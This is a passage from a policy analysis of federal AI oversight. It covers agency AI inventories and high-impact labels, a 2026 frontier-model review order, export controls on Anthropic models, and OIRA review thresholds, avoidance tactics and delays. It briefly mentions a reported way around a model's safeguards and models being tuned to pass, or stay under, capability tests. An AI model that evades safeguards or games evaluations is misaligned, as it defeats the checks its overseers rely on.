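The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses of any agency, filled in a lot of missing information, and several agencies withdrew systems. But the agencies that gave no update include some whose AI can do the most harm. Homeland Security agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identities by matching the image against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains part of the delay. But it had a year's notice,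 and the Biden rules had required similar safeguards before that.

Relabeling is harder to judge. The Energy Department relabeled two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be right, because an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency removed its own duty to comply by changing the label around the time of the deadline, and it did not need anyone else's agreement.

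Agencies have rarely used waivers so far. FedScoop found one in use, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Given the gaps in the inventories, waivers seem more likely to be rare because agencies have easier options than because they are meeting the requirements. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification each year, while a decision that a use is not high-impact requires a written explanation. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

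When FedScoop compared agencies' compliance plans in 2025, they were classifying their AI in different ways. Central guidance could make the labels more consistent, but it could also reduce the range of uses that count as high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB, however, lists AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring as presumed high-impact. The two documents are compatible if a person makes each hiring decision. But the case for calling the software a support tool is much weaker if hundreds of people apply and it determines whose applications a manager reads first.

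Human oversight also requires enough staff. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Green's research, discussed earlier, suggests that people are unreliable overseers of algorithms even when they are available. Under M-25-21, an agency that cannot staff the oversight required for a high-impact use must either stop the use or ask its own Chief AI Officer for a waiver.

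### Review of public-sector AI in Canada and Australia

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess automated systems with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the department publishes the result. Systems above the lowest level also need peer review by qualified experts. A fixed questionnaire leaves officials less room for interpretation than the phrase "principal basis," though they still choose the answers.

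In New South Wales, state agencies assess their own AI projects and send the riskier ones to an AI review committee for advice. The Australian federal government has adopted the idea of a review committee for its own high-risk uses. This approach is closer to Gavoor and Teperdjian's proposal than anything in M-25-21, because people outside the agency look at the project before it goes ahead. But the committee still relies on agencies to identify the right projects in their first assessment. A power like OIRA's to correct an agency's list would be a useful addition.

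### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The federal government had some access to private models before the June 2026 order. Earlier that year, the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading AI companies that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Interest in a more formal process grew in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

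President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, but they acknowledged that its 90-day window before release would slow companies down in a fast-moving race.

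The order that Trump signed on June 2 has a shorter window. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), review would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities, using classified tests. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model."
2. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
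3. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
4. The company and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, would not be covered on that ground. The order also does not specify what the government should do if it finds a serious problem during the 30 days. That is consistent with a voluntary scheme, but it left companies to guess what would happen if they and the government disagreed.

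In the order, the administration explains its approach by saying that it does not want to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and that advanced AI raises national security concerns that agencies need to handle together. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

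### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from a US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method could have let someone use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

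The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of export controls unprecedented in several ways. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. The legal difficulty is that the letter applied to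 every foreign person in every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Meanwhile, on June 26, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos but not Fable. On June 30, it withdrew the controls, and Anthropic announced that Fable would be available worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that, in a letter, he also cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

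The controls lasted 18 days, which is a long time for a company's main product to be unavailable. Lawsuits usually take longer than that, so even a weak legal claim can give the government a strong bargaining position.

On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

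### An unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a process that could affect how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details were confidential. On September 2, the nonprofit Protect Democracy announced that it was suing to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News.

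The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect testing in other countries, because an allied government that cannot see an American company's unreleased model has to rely on Washington's judgment or wait until the model is public.

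There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret, since a published list of hacking tests would tell attackers what the government worries about and let companies train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that once the Commerce Department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them as an export control that applies to every developer.

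### Is the review a licensing system?

Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. He says the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may have it early, and when the public may use it. He accepts that no single step creates such a system, but argues that after the action against Anthropic, every company knows what may happen if it refuses a request.

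Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser who wrote the June critique for the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. His argument does not depend on his general view of the administration. The federal government also has influence as a buyer, and Lawfare points out that "voluntary" means something different for companies that sell to it.

The June order states only that its own section on frontier models does not authorize licensing. It does not prevent the Commerce Department from using a separate law, such as the one cited in the Anthropic letter, so Conner overstates the conflict by calling the letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. The government can keep the framework voluntary and still restrict a model through export controls, which makes the disclaimer much less useful to companies than it first appears.

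Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects more strongly to the lack of limits on what officials can do next. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell a security decision from retaliation. Officials could also favor a company or political group when they choose trusted partners. Conner presents these abuses as hypothetical, but the secrecy would make them difficult to detect.

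Two articles in Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticize the order for opposite reasons. The first argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute, and notes that the order invokes no statutory authority. The second considers review worthwhile but objects that it is voluntary and so cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound." Both criticisms have some force. The government has no clear general power to require review, so a determined company might refuse and win in court. But a company that depends on federal contracts, or fears suddenly losing access to its customers, is unlikely to try.

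Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would give the government firmer authority than it has now, and give companies a way to contest its decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the voluntary order, also think a stable policy will have to come from Congress.

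## Which decisions are sent for review

Any central reviewer needs a rule that determines which decisions it examines. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and an office of about 45 people cannot study them all closely. Under Reagan's order, OIRA reviewed more than 2,000 drafts a year, according to Acs and Cameron's *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (2013). Clinton's order reduced the load by limiting review to significant rules.

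### The test for a significant rule

Under Executive Order 12866, a draft is significant if it may do any of the following:

- Have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or do material harm to the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments.
- Seriously conflict with what another agency is doing or planning.
- Materially change the budgetary impact of benefits, grants, fees or loans, or the rights of the people who receive them.
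- Raise novel legal or policy issues.

A rule that meets the first test is called "economically significant," and the agency must prepare the fullest analysis for it. The $100 million can be benefits, costs or transfers (money that moves from one group to another) in any one year, so a rule that mostly saves people money can qualify. President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump lowered it back to $100 million in 2025.

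The threshold determines fewer reviews than its prominence suggests. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, cite Sunstein's report that more than 80 percent of the rules OIRA reviews fall below it and qualify under the other criteria. Raising it to $200 million therefore probably reduced the number of full analyses more than the number of reviews. A fixed threshold gradually covers smaller rules as inflation lowers its real value. An impact of $100 million in 2013 was equivalent to only $39 million in 1981 dollars.

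Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under Clinton, said the broader criteria were meant to let the office review controversial rules without having to review every rule, according to *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a student article in the Harvard Law Review. In memorandum M-25-24, OMB has since broadened its reading of the criterion on novel issues to include concerns under the "major questions doctrine." Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

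OIRA makes the final decision on whether a rule is significant. Heinzerling, a critic of the office who was a senior EPA official under Obama, writes in *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code* that it "finds a lot significant." But OIRA's decision depends on what the agency tells it, and an agency's list of planned rules often describes each one only briefly.

### The extension to independent agencies

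Until 2025, the order left out agencies that Congress had set up to be independent of the White House, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Whether a president could require them to submit their rules was disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Review of Independent Regulatory Commission Rulemaking* (2012) describes a Senate bill that would have explicitly authorized the President to do so.

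President Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies without a statute by signing Executive Order 14215 in February 2025. OMB memorandum M-25-24, dated April 17, told the agencies to comply fully by April 21. They now send OIRA every stage of a planned rule so that OIRA can decide whether the rule is significant. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. Commissions must also change their voting procedures so that they publish the text OIRA cleared, and they may not disclose a draft before OIRA clears it unless a statute requires them to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to submit its guidance as well as its rules, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance fact sheet (McGuire 2026).

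Mendelson and Wiener listed independence as a possible way to escape review. An agency's allies could persuade Congress to move a task to an independent body, as Congress did when it gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau functions that had belonged to executive departments. The 2025 order mostly removes this option, although another president could restore it.

### How agencies can avoid review

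*Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou 2013) compares an agency to a trial judge facing appeal. Both dislike being reversed, and a reversal can waste years of an agency's work. The President has limited time and staff, so an agency can protect a decision by making its review take more of both. Nou, who had worked at OIRA, expects agencies to do this more when they think the President will disagree with them.

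An agency could try to avoid review by dividing a rule with an expected impact of $150 million into two rules of $75 million each, neither of which would be economically significant. It could also understate a rule's effects by relying on studies that predict small ones. *OIRA Avoidance* reports that Donald Arbuckle, a former acting head of OIRA, said EPA was particularly skilled at using low estimates to keep rules under the threshold.

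Some agencies label a rule as not significant. In 2011, the Agriculture Department issued a rule requiring its contractors to certify that they and their suppliers complied with all labor laws, with liability for false claims if they were wrong. The department labeled the rule not significant, and OMB did not review it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the rule plainly raised novel issues. Nou does not decide who was right, but the case shows that an agency's initial label can determine whether OMB reviews a rule.

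An agency can also make policy without issuing a rule. Guidance documents explain how an agency interprets the law or intends to use its powers. They aren't legally binding, but companies often follow them. A 2007 order by President George W. Bush formally made significant guidance subject to review. President Obama revoked the order, though his budget director said that review would continue. OIRA's records show that it reviewed at most eight documents with "guidance" in their titles in any year from 1998 to 2013. M-25-24 again covers guidance explicitly, but it excludes decisions in individual cases, which an agency can also use to make policy. EPA effectively set policy on mountaintop mining partly through permit decisions on 175 sites, according to an article that Mendelson and Wiener cite.

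An agency could also time its submissions to limit scrutiny. Review does not excuse missing a deadline set by a statute or court, so an agency that submits a draft rule just before the deadline leaves OIRA little time to object. It could also submit many rules at once, hoping that each gets less attention.

Mendelson and Wiener conjecture that the most discussed tactics for avoiding OIRA review do not work well. OIRA deals with the same agencies year after year, and it can respond to evasion by examining everything else the agency sends. Companies that dislike a rule will also tell OIRA about it. For a time, EPA agreed to submit rules with an impact above just $25 million, partly to deter it from splitting rules. Mendelson and Wiener also conjecture that enforcement cases and lawsuit settlements are more likely to escape review, because OIRA has no regular part in them.

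### Weak evidence on avoidance

*OIRA Avoidance* compared the labels agencies first gave their rules in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of planned rules, with OIRA's later decisions. At three agencies, between 18 and 30 percent of the economically significant rules had first appeared under a lower label. Mendelson and Wiener consider this weak evidence because the first entry may come long before an agency knows what a rule will contain, and because some rules moved from a higher label to a lower one. A better test would use the label at the time of submission.

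Acs and Cameron looked for avoidance by counting the rules that agencies produced. If close review leads agencies to split rules, the agencies that OIRA examines most closely should propose fewer large rules and more small ones. The study covered 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions from 1995 to 2010. Presidents appointed the commissions' members, but OIRA did not review their rules, so comparing them with the executive agencies helped separate the effect of review from the effect of new appointees.

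During the George W. Bush administration, OIRA concentrated on agencies such as EPA and the Department of Education. Acs and Cameron found that these agencies did not issue fewer economically significant rules as a result, and found no evidence that they split rules into smaller ones. The number of smaller rules did fall, apparently because of the people Bush appointed. These results make widespread splitting unlikely, but an agency could easily have split two or three important rules without a noticeable change in the totals. Acs and Cameron also did not test whether agencies bunched their rules to overwhelm OIRA.

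Connor Raso, whose work Mendelson and Wiener summarize, found little sign that agencies used guidance to avoid public comment. But he found that agencies may avoid analyses required by statute when the statute allows many exemptions and the risk of a penalty is low. An agency that labels its own AI without an outside check is in a similar position.

### The rule that no agency proposes

OIRA reviews what agencies send, so it ordinarily does not see a decision to do nothing. If EPA never proposes a limit on a pollutant, OIRA has no draft to review, however much harm the pollutant does. Review can also contribute to inaction. Nou cites a Congressional Research Service report in which some agencies said they did not propose certain provisions because they expected OIRA to object.

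Nou's analysis treats inaction as having no new effects because it preserves the status quo. That is reasonable for studying how an agency departs from the status quo, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a reviewer might prevent. Acs and Cameron's results suggest that tougher review under Bush did not discourage large rules. However, OIRA existed under every administration they compared, so they could not show what agencies would have proposed without it.

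As a partial remedy, OIRA can send an agency a prompt letter suggesting a problem to address, but the agency does not have to act on it. Mendelson and Wiener list stronger options, such as reviewing an agency's refusal of a public petition for a rule.

An AI review office that examined only new proposals would also miss an agency that kept a slow, error-prone manual process when a well-tested tool could help, or one that failed to replace an old algorithm that was wrongly denying claims. The harm from the old algorithm is probably easier to catch, because people can complain about a system that exists. The office could let them petition for a review, and could use agencies' inventories to find systems that nobody had examined for years.

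### How AI could escape review

Most of the tactics agencies use to avoid review of rules have an equivalent for AI. For example, an agency could divide a claims system into a tool that reads documents, a tool that scores risk and a tool that drafts letters, then argue that none of them is the "principal basis" for a decision, the phrase on which OMB's definition of high-impact AI depends.

Other systems may go unreviewed by accident. A vendor can add an AI feature to office software the agency already uses, so no official decides to adopt it. A pilot exempt from OMB's safeguards can grow until it handles most of an office's cases. An update can change a system's results without changing its name or its entry in the inventory.

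Mendelson and Wiener's reasons for optimism are weaker for a central AI office. Like OIRA, it would deal with the same agencies repeatedly and could punish evasion. But it would get fewer tips from outside. A company usually knows about a rule that will cost it money, while a person whose benefit claim has been delayed may not know that software ranked the claim. Agencies also use AI in enforcement and individual decisions, where OIRA has the least experience. White House officials traditionally stay out of individual cases, for good reason, but a reviewer could examine the AI system without discussing anyone's case.

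### Four possible entry tests

Suppose an agency pays $300,000 a year for software that ranks two million benefit claims by likelihood of fraud, and investigators open the highest-ranked claims. Whether the software is sent for review would depend on what the entry test measures.

A test based on use selects software for review according to what it does, which is the best guide to the harm it could cause. If the test also depends on how much the software influences the decision, an agency can easily avoid review by saying that its investigators decide. A test that covered any AI used to select people for fraud investigations would be much harder to avoid, but it would also cover more minor tools, which would need a short form of review.

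The **affected people** test is probably the hardest of the four to game. The agency already counts its claims for its budget and public statistics, so it would struggle to deny that the software affects two million people. An agency could introduce the software one region at a time, but the reviewer could add the regions together. The more serious weakness is that the test misses tools that severely harm a few people, such as one that leads police to the wrong suspect.

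Spending also leaves records, such as contracts and invoices, that an agency cannot easily change. But $300,000 is a small sum for a federal agency, and the amount does not indicate how the software affects the people whose claims it ranks. An agency could also buy the software as part of a larger contract. Spending records would be more useful for finding AI that is missing from an inventory than for deciding what to review.

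**Model capability.** Capability is a poor test for most government AI. A capability threshold would miss the fraud software if it were a simple statistical formula, but would catch a very capable model that only summarizes meetings. The test makes more sense for frontier models before release, when nobody yet knows all the ways people will use them, though a company could still tune a model to stay just below a known threshold. A fixed threshold would also catch more ordinary models as the technology improved, much as inflation has lowered the real value of OIRA's $100 million threshold.

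For agencies' own AI, the best way to select systems for review is probably to combine a list of sensitive uses with a count of affected people. The reviewer should also be able to require review of a system that meets neither test. OIRA's experience supports this power, since most of the rules it reviews qualify under criteria other than the dollar threshold.

### Checking the labels

A central office could require agencies to get its consent before they rebut OMB's presumption that a listed use is high-impact. It could have a deadline for deciding, like the ten working days OIRA has to check how agencies label their rules. Agencies rebutted the presumption for 110 uses in 2025, and at that rate the office would make about two decisions a week. The office would also have to update the list as new uses appeared, and until it added them it would have to rely on its power to call in systems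 for review.

The office could check a random sample of the rest. Mendelson and Wiener list spot checks as one possible response to agencies avoiding OIRA review. The 2025 inventories contain 3,166 uses without a high-impact label. If 3 percent of them should have had one, a random sample of 150 would include four or five mistakes on average, with only about a 1 percent chance of including none. The office would then have a reasonable estimate of how common mislabeling was. Nobody has a similar estimate for avoidance of OIRA review.

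A sample of that size would be a weaker deterrent, because each system would have less than a 5 percent chance of being selected. An agency would have more reason to label its systems honestly if one serious mistake led the office to check all of the agency's labels. Random checks of an inventory also cannot find systems that the agency left out. To find those, the office would need purchasing records and complaints from staff and the public.

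Mendelson and Wiener argue that the right amount of avoidance of review is above zero, because each extra check takes time that reviewers could spend on something more important. Similarly, an AI review office that examined every search tool would have less time for systems that decide whether people get benefits.

### When an update needs another review

M-25-24 requires an agency to resubmit a rule if it makes a substantive change after OIRA has cleared the rule. Caputo's proposal to require new steps after a material change would do something similar for AI, but someone has to decide which changes are material.

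A reviewer could make this less a matter of opinion by having the agency run a fixed set of old cases through each new version. If more than, say, 5 percent of the results changed, or the error rate rose for any group, the agency would have to report it. The agency should compare each new version with the one the office last reviewed. Otherwise, a vendor's monthly updates could each change 1 percent of the results, and after a year as many as 12 percent could be different without any single update reaching the limit.

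The old cases would not reveal a change in the kinds of claims people make, and they would be little use if staff gave a general-purpose model an entirely new task. A new task should therefore count as a new use, even if the model is the same. A pilot should go to the reviewer once it has affected a set number of people or run for a set number of months, even if the agency still calls it a pilot.

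## How long review takes

Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA 90 calendar days to review most draft rules. It allows ten working days for preliminary notices that come before a proposed rule, and 45 days for a draft whose supporting information OIRA has already reviewed, as long as the facts have not materially changed. In most years OIRA's reviews have averaged well under 90 days, but it has held some rules for years despite the deadline.

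### Why the deadline binds weakly

The 1993 executive order lets the director of OMB extend a review once, by up to 30 days. The same sentence allows an extension "at the request of the agency head" and gives no limit. OIRA took this to mean that an agency could ask for an indefinite extension, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, rejects that reading in *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short*. It argues that the order allows 90 days plus a single 30-day extension. OIRA's October 2025 memorandum, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, comes close to the center's view. A footnote describes one 30-day extension, which either the OMB director or the agency head can initiate.

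The open-ended reading may do harm mainly because OIRA often asks agencies to request time they may not want. An agency head works for the President and will need OIRA's clearance for other rules, and so has good reason to agree. By agreeing, the agency gives up its best protection, the right to publish the rule if OIRA lets the review period run out. People outside the government who are waiting for the rule cannot sue to enforce the deadline.

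### Copeland's study

In 2013, ACUS commissioned Curtis Copeland, a former specialist at the Congressional Research Service, to find out how long reviews were taking. He used data from RegInfo, the government's public database of reviews, and interviewed senior officials from 11 departments and agencies. They spoke anonymously so they could criticize OIRA without fear of retaliation.

The average review took about 50 days from 1994 to 2011. It rose to 79 days in 2012 and to 140 days in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that took more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. Two agencies had average review times above 90 days in 2011, and 17 did in the first half of 2013.

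ACUS's *Statement #18* (2013), which drew on the study, lists the causes the officials named. Some people in the White House did not want costly or controversial rules to come out in an election year. Other agencies and White House offices took longer to comment on drafts. OIRA was reluctant to use return letters, so drafts it would neither clear nor reject remained under review. It also had fewer staff, as several former OIRA officials agreed.

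Much of this evidence comes from the agencies under review, which had reason to blame OIRA. The account of election-related delays, though, is specific and has outside support. Pacific Standard's *The Secretive White House Office Lobbyists Use to Block Government Regulation* reports that, according to senior EPA staff, agency heads returned from White House meetings with spoken instructions to hold controversial rules unless they were absolutely necessary. The Washington Post separately interviewed seven current and former administration officials and reported politically motivated delays of up to a year. More staff would not have shortened those reviews, because the delay was deliberate.

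The true delays were probably longer than the figures show. OIRA sometimes reviewed drafts informally before agencies formally submitted them, and that time does not count toward the 90 days. Some officials said they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule at all, and in some cases got it only by accepting every change OIRA wanted. OIRA then cleared some major rules within a day or two of submission, so they appear in the statistics as very fast reviews. Copeland also found some evidence that OIRA marked drafts as received later than agencies had sent them.

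The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that the agency decide when to submit a draft rule, and that the review period start at submission. It also recommended that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) give other agencies a timetable for their comments. If OIRA could not finish its review within a reasonable time, and in any event within 180 days, ACUS said it should explain the delay publicly or return the rule.

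The Center for Progressive Reform's *ACUS's final statement on OIRA Is weak tea* objected that the 180-day figure came from "thin air" and might encourage OIRA to ignore the shorter limit in the order. That criticism of the number is fair, but a duty to give reasons would have been an improvement, because the order does not require OIRA to explain a late review. Because ACUS issued its advice as a statement instead of a formal recommendation, it would not monitor whether OIRA followed the advice.

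### What an average leaves out

The 140-day average is partly misleading because it includes a rule only once its review ends. Suppose an office clears ten rules after 50 days each and leaves two difficult ones pending. Its average is 50 days, however long those two have been waiting. If it later clears them after 700 days each, along with ten more rules that took 50 days each, its average rises to 158 days for the period in which it cleared its backlog.

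Howard Shelanski, who became OIRA administrator in June 2013, made long-running reviews a priority. Reviews pending for more than a year fell from 51 in mid-May to 27 in mid-September, and to 21 by the following March, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). Fourteen of those 21 had lasted more than two years, so the hardest disputes remained.

Grouping rules by the date agencies submitted them is more informative. Of the rules that agencies sent to OIRA from September 2012 to February 2013, ACUS found that only 10 percent spent longer than six months under review. For the reviews that OIRA completed in the first half of 2013, the figure was nearly 30 percent. Reviews were therefore getting faster while the reported average was at its highest. An AI review office could avoid this confusion by publishing the age of every pending case alongside its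 averages.

### The silica rule

In February 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent OIRA a proposed rule to lower workers' exposure to silica dust, which mining and cement manufacturing produce. The dust causes silicosis, an incurable lung disease. OSHA predicted the rule would save 700 lives and prevent 1,600 new cases of silicosis each year. Industry groups argued the costs far outweighed the benefits. OIRA kept the draft for two and a half years and sent back a revised version in August 2013.

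Even with a 30-day extension, the review was due by the end of June 2011, but it ran about 26 months longer. If OSHA was right that the rule would save 700 lives a year, and the review delayed the final rule by the full 26 months, the delay led to roughly 1,500 deaths. Neither assumption is certain. OSHA still had to take comments on the proposal and might have made up some of the time later. The review may also have improved the rule, but OIRA did not have to show that it had or explain why it took so long.

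A long review can also end without a decision on the rule. The Transportation Department's rule requiring rear-view cameras in passenger cars spent a year and a half at OIRA before the department withdrew it. According to the department's data, drivers backing up injured about 15,000 people a year and killed about 200, mostly children and elderly people. Critics of OIRA cite these cases because they are extreme, and an average of 50 or 80 days does not reveal them.

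### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

OIRA completes reviews faster now than it did in 2013. *Chapter 6*, a survey of reviews through 2025 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, gives an average of 60 days in *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (The Regulatory Review, 2025).

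Some independent agencies' rules have moved through OIRA quickly since the President extended review to them in 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) lists 20 completed reviews as of September 1, 2026. They took 11 to 211 days, with an average of 63. Half took 43 days or less, and four took more than 90. The alliance reports an average of 70 days, which appears to include four pending reviews. One of those, of a final rule on credit ratings, had lasted 358 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting its rules at the President's direction, so these figures may not predict how long OIRA would take to review an independent agency's rule that the White House disliked.

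In October 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, shortened the deadline for reviewing deregulatory actions. His memorandum sets a presumptive maximum of 28 days for actions that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful," meaning it can tell they are illegal by reading them against the statute and other law. OIRA can take longer over repeals that are technically complex, deregulate entire sectors or are likely to cause a lot of litigation. Clark justified the change by saying that rulemaking has "ossified," a term legal scholars use when so many procedures have accumulated that agencies struggle to act.

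Dudley objects that "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability will necessarily suffer." She also thinks haste may backfire, because courts hold a repeal to the same standard as a new rule and are less likely to uphold one backed by little analysis. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) adds that the changes give outsiders fewer chances to take part. The law firm expects this to hurt small businesses and tribal governments most, because they cannot afford to monitor OMB and the agencies closely.

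Dudley's objection is strongest for the 14-day limit. Two weeks gives another agency very little time to read a draft, consult its experts and reply. A repeal can also affect as many people as the original rule did. Her objection is weaker for simple repeals, which may not need 60 days. OIRA may be slower than the memorandum suggests. In December 2025, Dudley found reviews only slightly shorter than before, and a proposed nuclear rule, "Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing," spent 78 days at OIRA in 2026.

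### Estimating the wait from public counts

Outsiders can estimate how long OIRA's reviews take from public counts by using Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. If the queue is roughly stable, the average review time equals the average number of cases pending divided by the rate at which the office completes them. For example, if a shop usually has ten customers inside and one leaves each minute, the average customer stays ten minutes.

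Ballotpedia records 147 pending reviews at the start of January 2024 and 97 a year later, for an average of 122. OIRA completed 554 reviews in 2024, or about 1.5 a day:

122 pending ÷ 1.5 completed per day ≈ 80 days

This is a rough estimate. Two counts may not represent the whole year, especially one in which OIRA completed 99 reviews in April and 15 in May. The queue also shrank by 50, so agencies submitted only about 504 drafts, and dividing by that rate instead gives 89 days. But unlike an average of completed reviews, this method includes rules that are still waiting, so OIRA cannot improve the result by leaving hard cases unfinished.

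A deadline alone would not clear a backlog at an AI review office. Suppose the office received all 445 high-impact uses from the agencies' 2025 inventories on its first day and could finish 300 reviews a year. The last agency in line would wait almost 18 months. Under a 90-day deadline, the office would either miss the deadline or approve most of the systems with almost no review. It would do better to phase in existing systems, starting with those that could do the most harm, and apply the deadline to new systems from the beginning.

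### When a model changes during the review

A vendor may change an AI system while reviewers are testing it. Suppose an agency submits fraud-ranking software like that described earlier, and the vendor updates it monthly. After a 90-day review, the agency would have approval for a version that is three updates old. The vendor might no longer sell that version, and the current one might make different mistakes. The agency could ask the vendor to freeze the software during the review, but might then miss security fixes.

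The office could instead let its approval carry over to any later version that passes the test on old cases described earlier, and review only the versions that fail. The 45-day limit for drafts that OIRA has seen before is a useful precedent for these repeat reviews, because the office would already know the system's purpose and whom it affects. But 45 days is too long for software that changes every month. A repeat review has to be shorter than the usual gap between major updates, or a new version will usually replace the one under review before the office finishes.

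Security fixes need a separate rule. In an emergency, Executive Order 12866 lets an agency notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the normal steps only as far as it can. An AI office could likewise let an agency install an urgent fix at once and send the test results afterward.

### What silence should mean at the deadline

An office will sometimes reach its deadline without a decision, so its rules need to state what happens next. Under Executive Order 12866, the agency may then publish its regulation, so silence formally works as approval. This rule puts pressure on the reviewer and protects the agency from neglect. It would suit an AI tool whose mistakes are small and easy to correct, such as one that sorts office mail. It would be risky for the fraud software, because an agency could submit dozens of systems in the same month, knowing that the office could not test them all, and wait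 for the deadline to pass.

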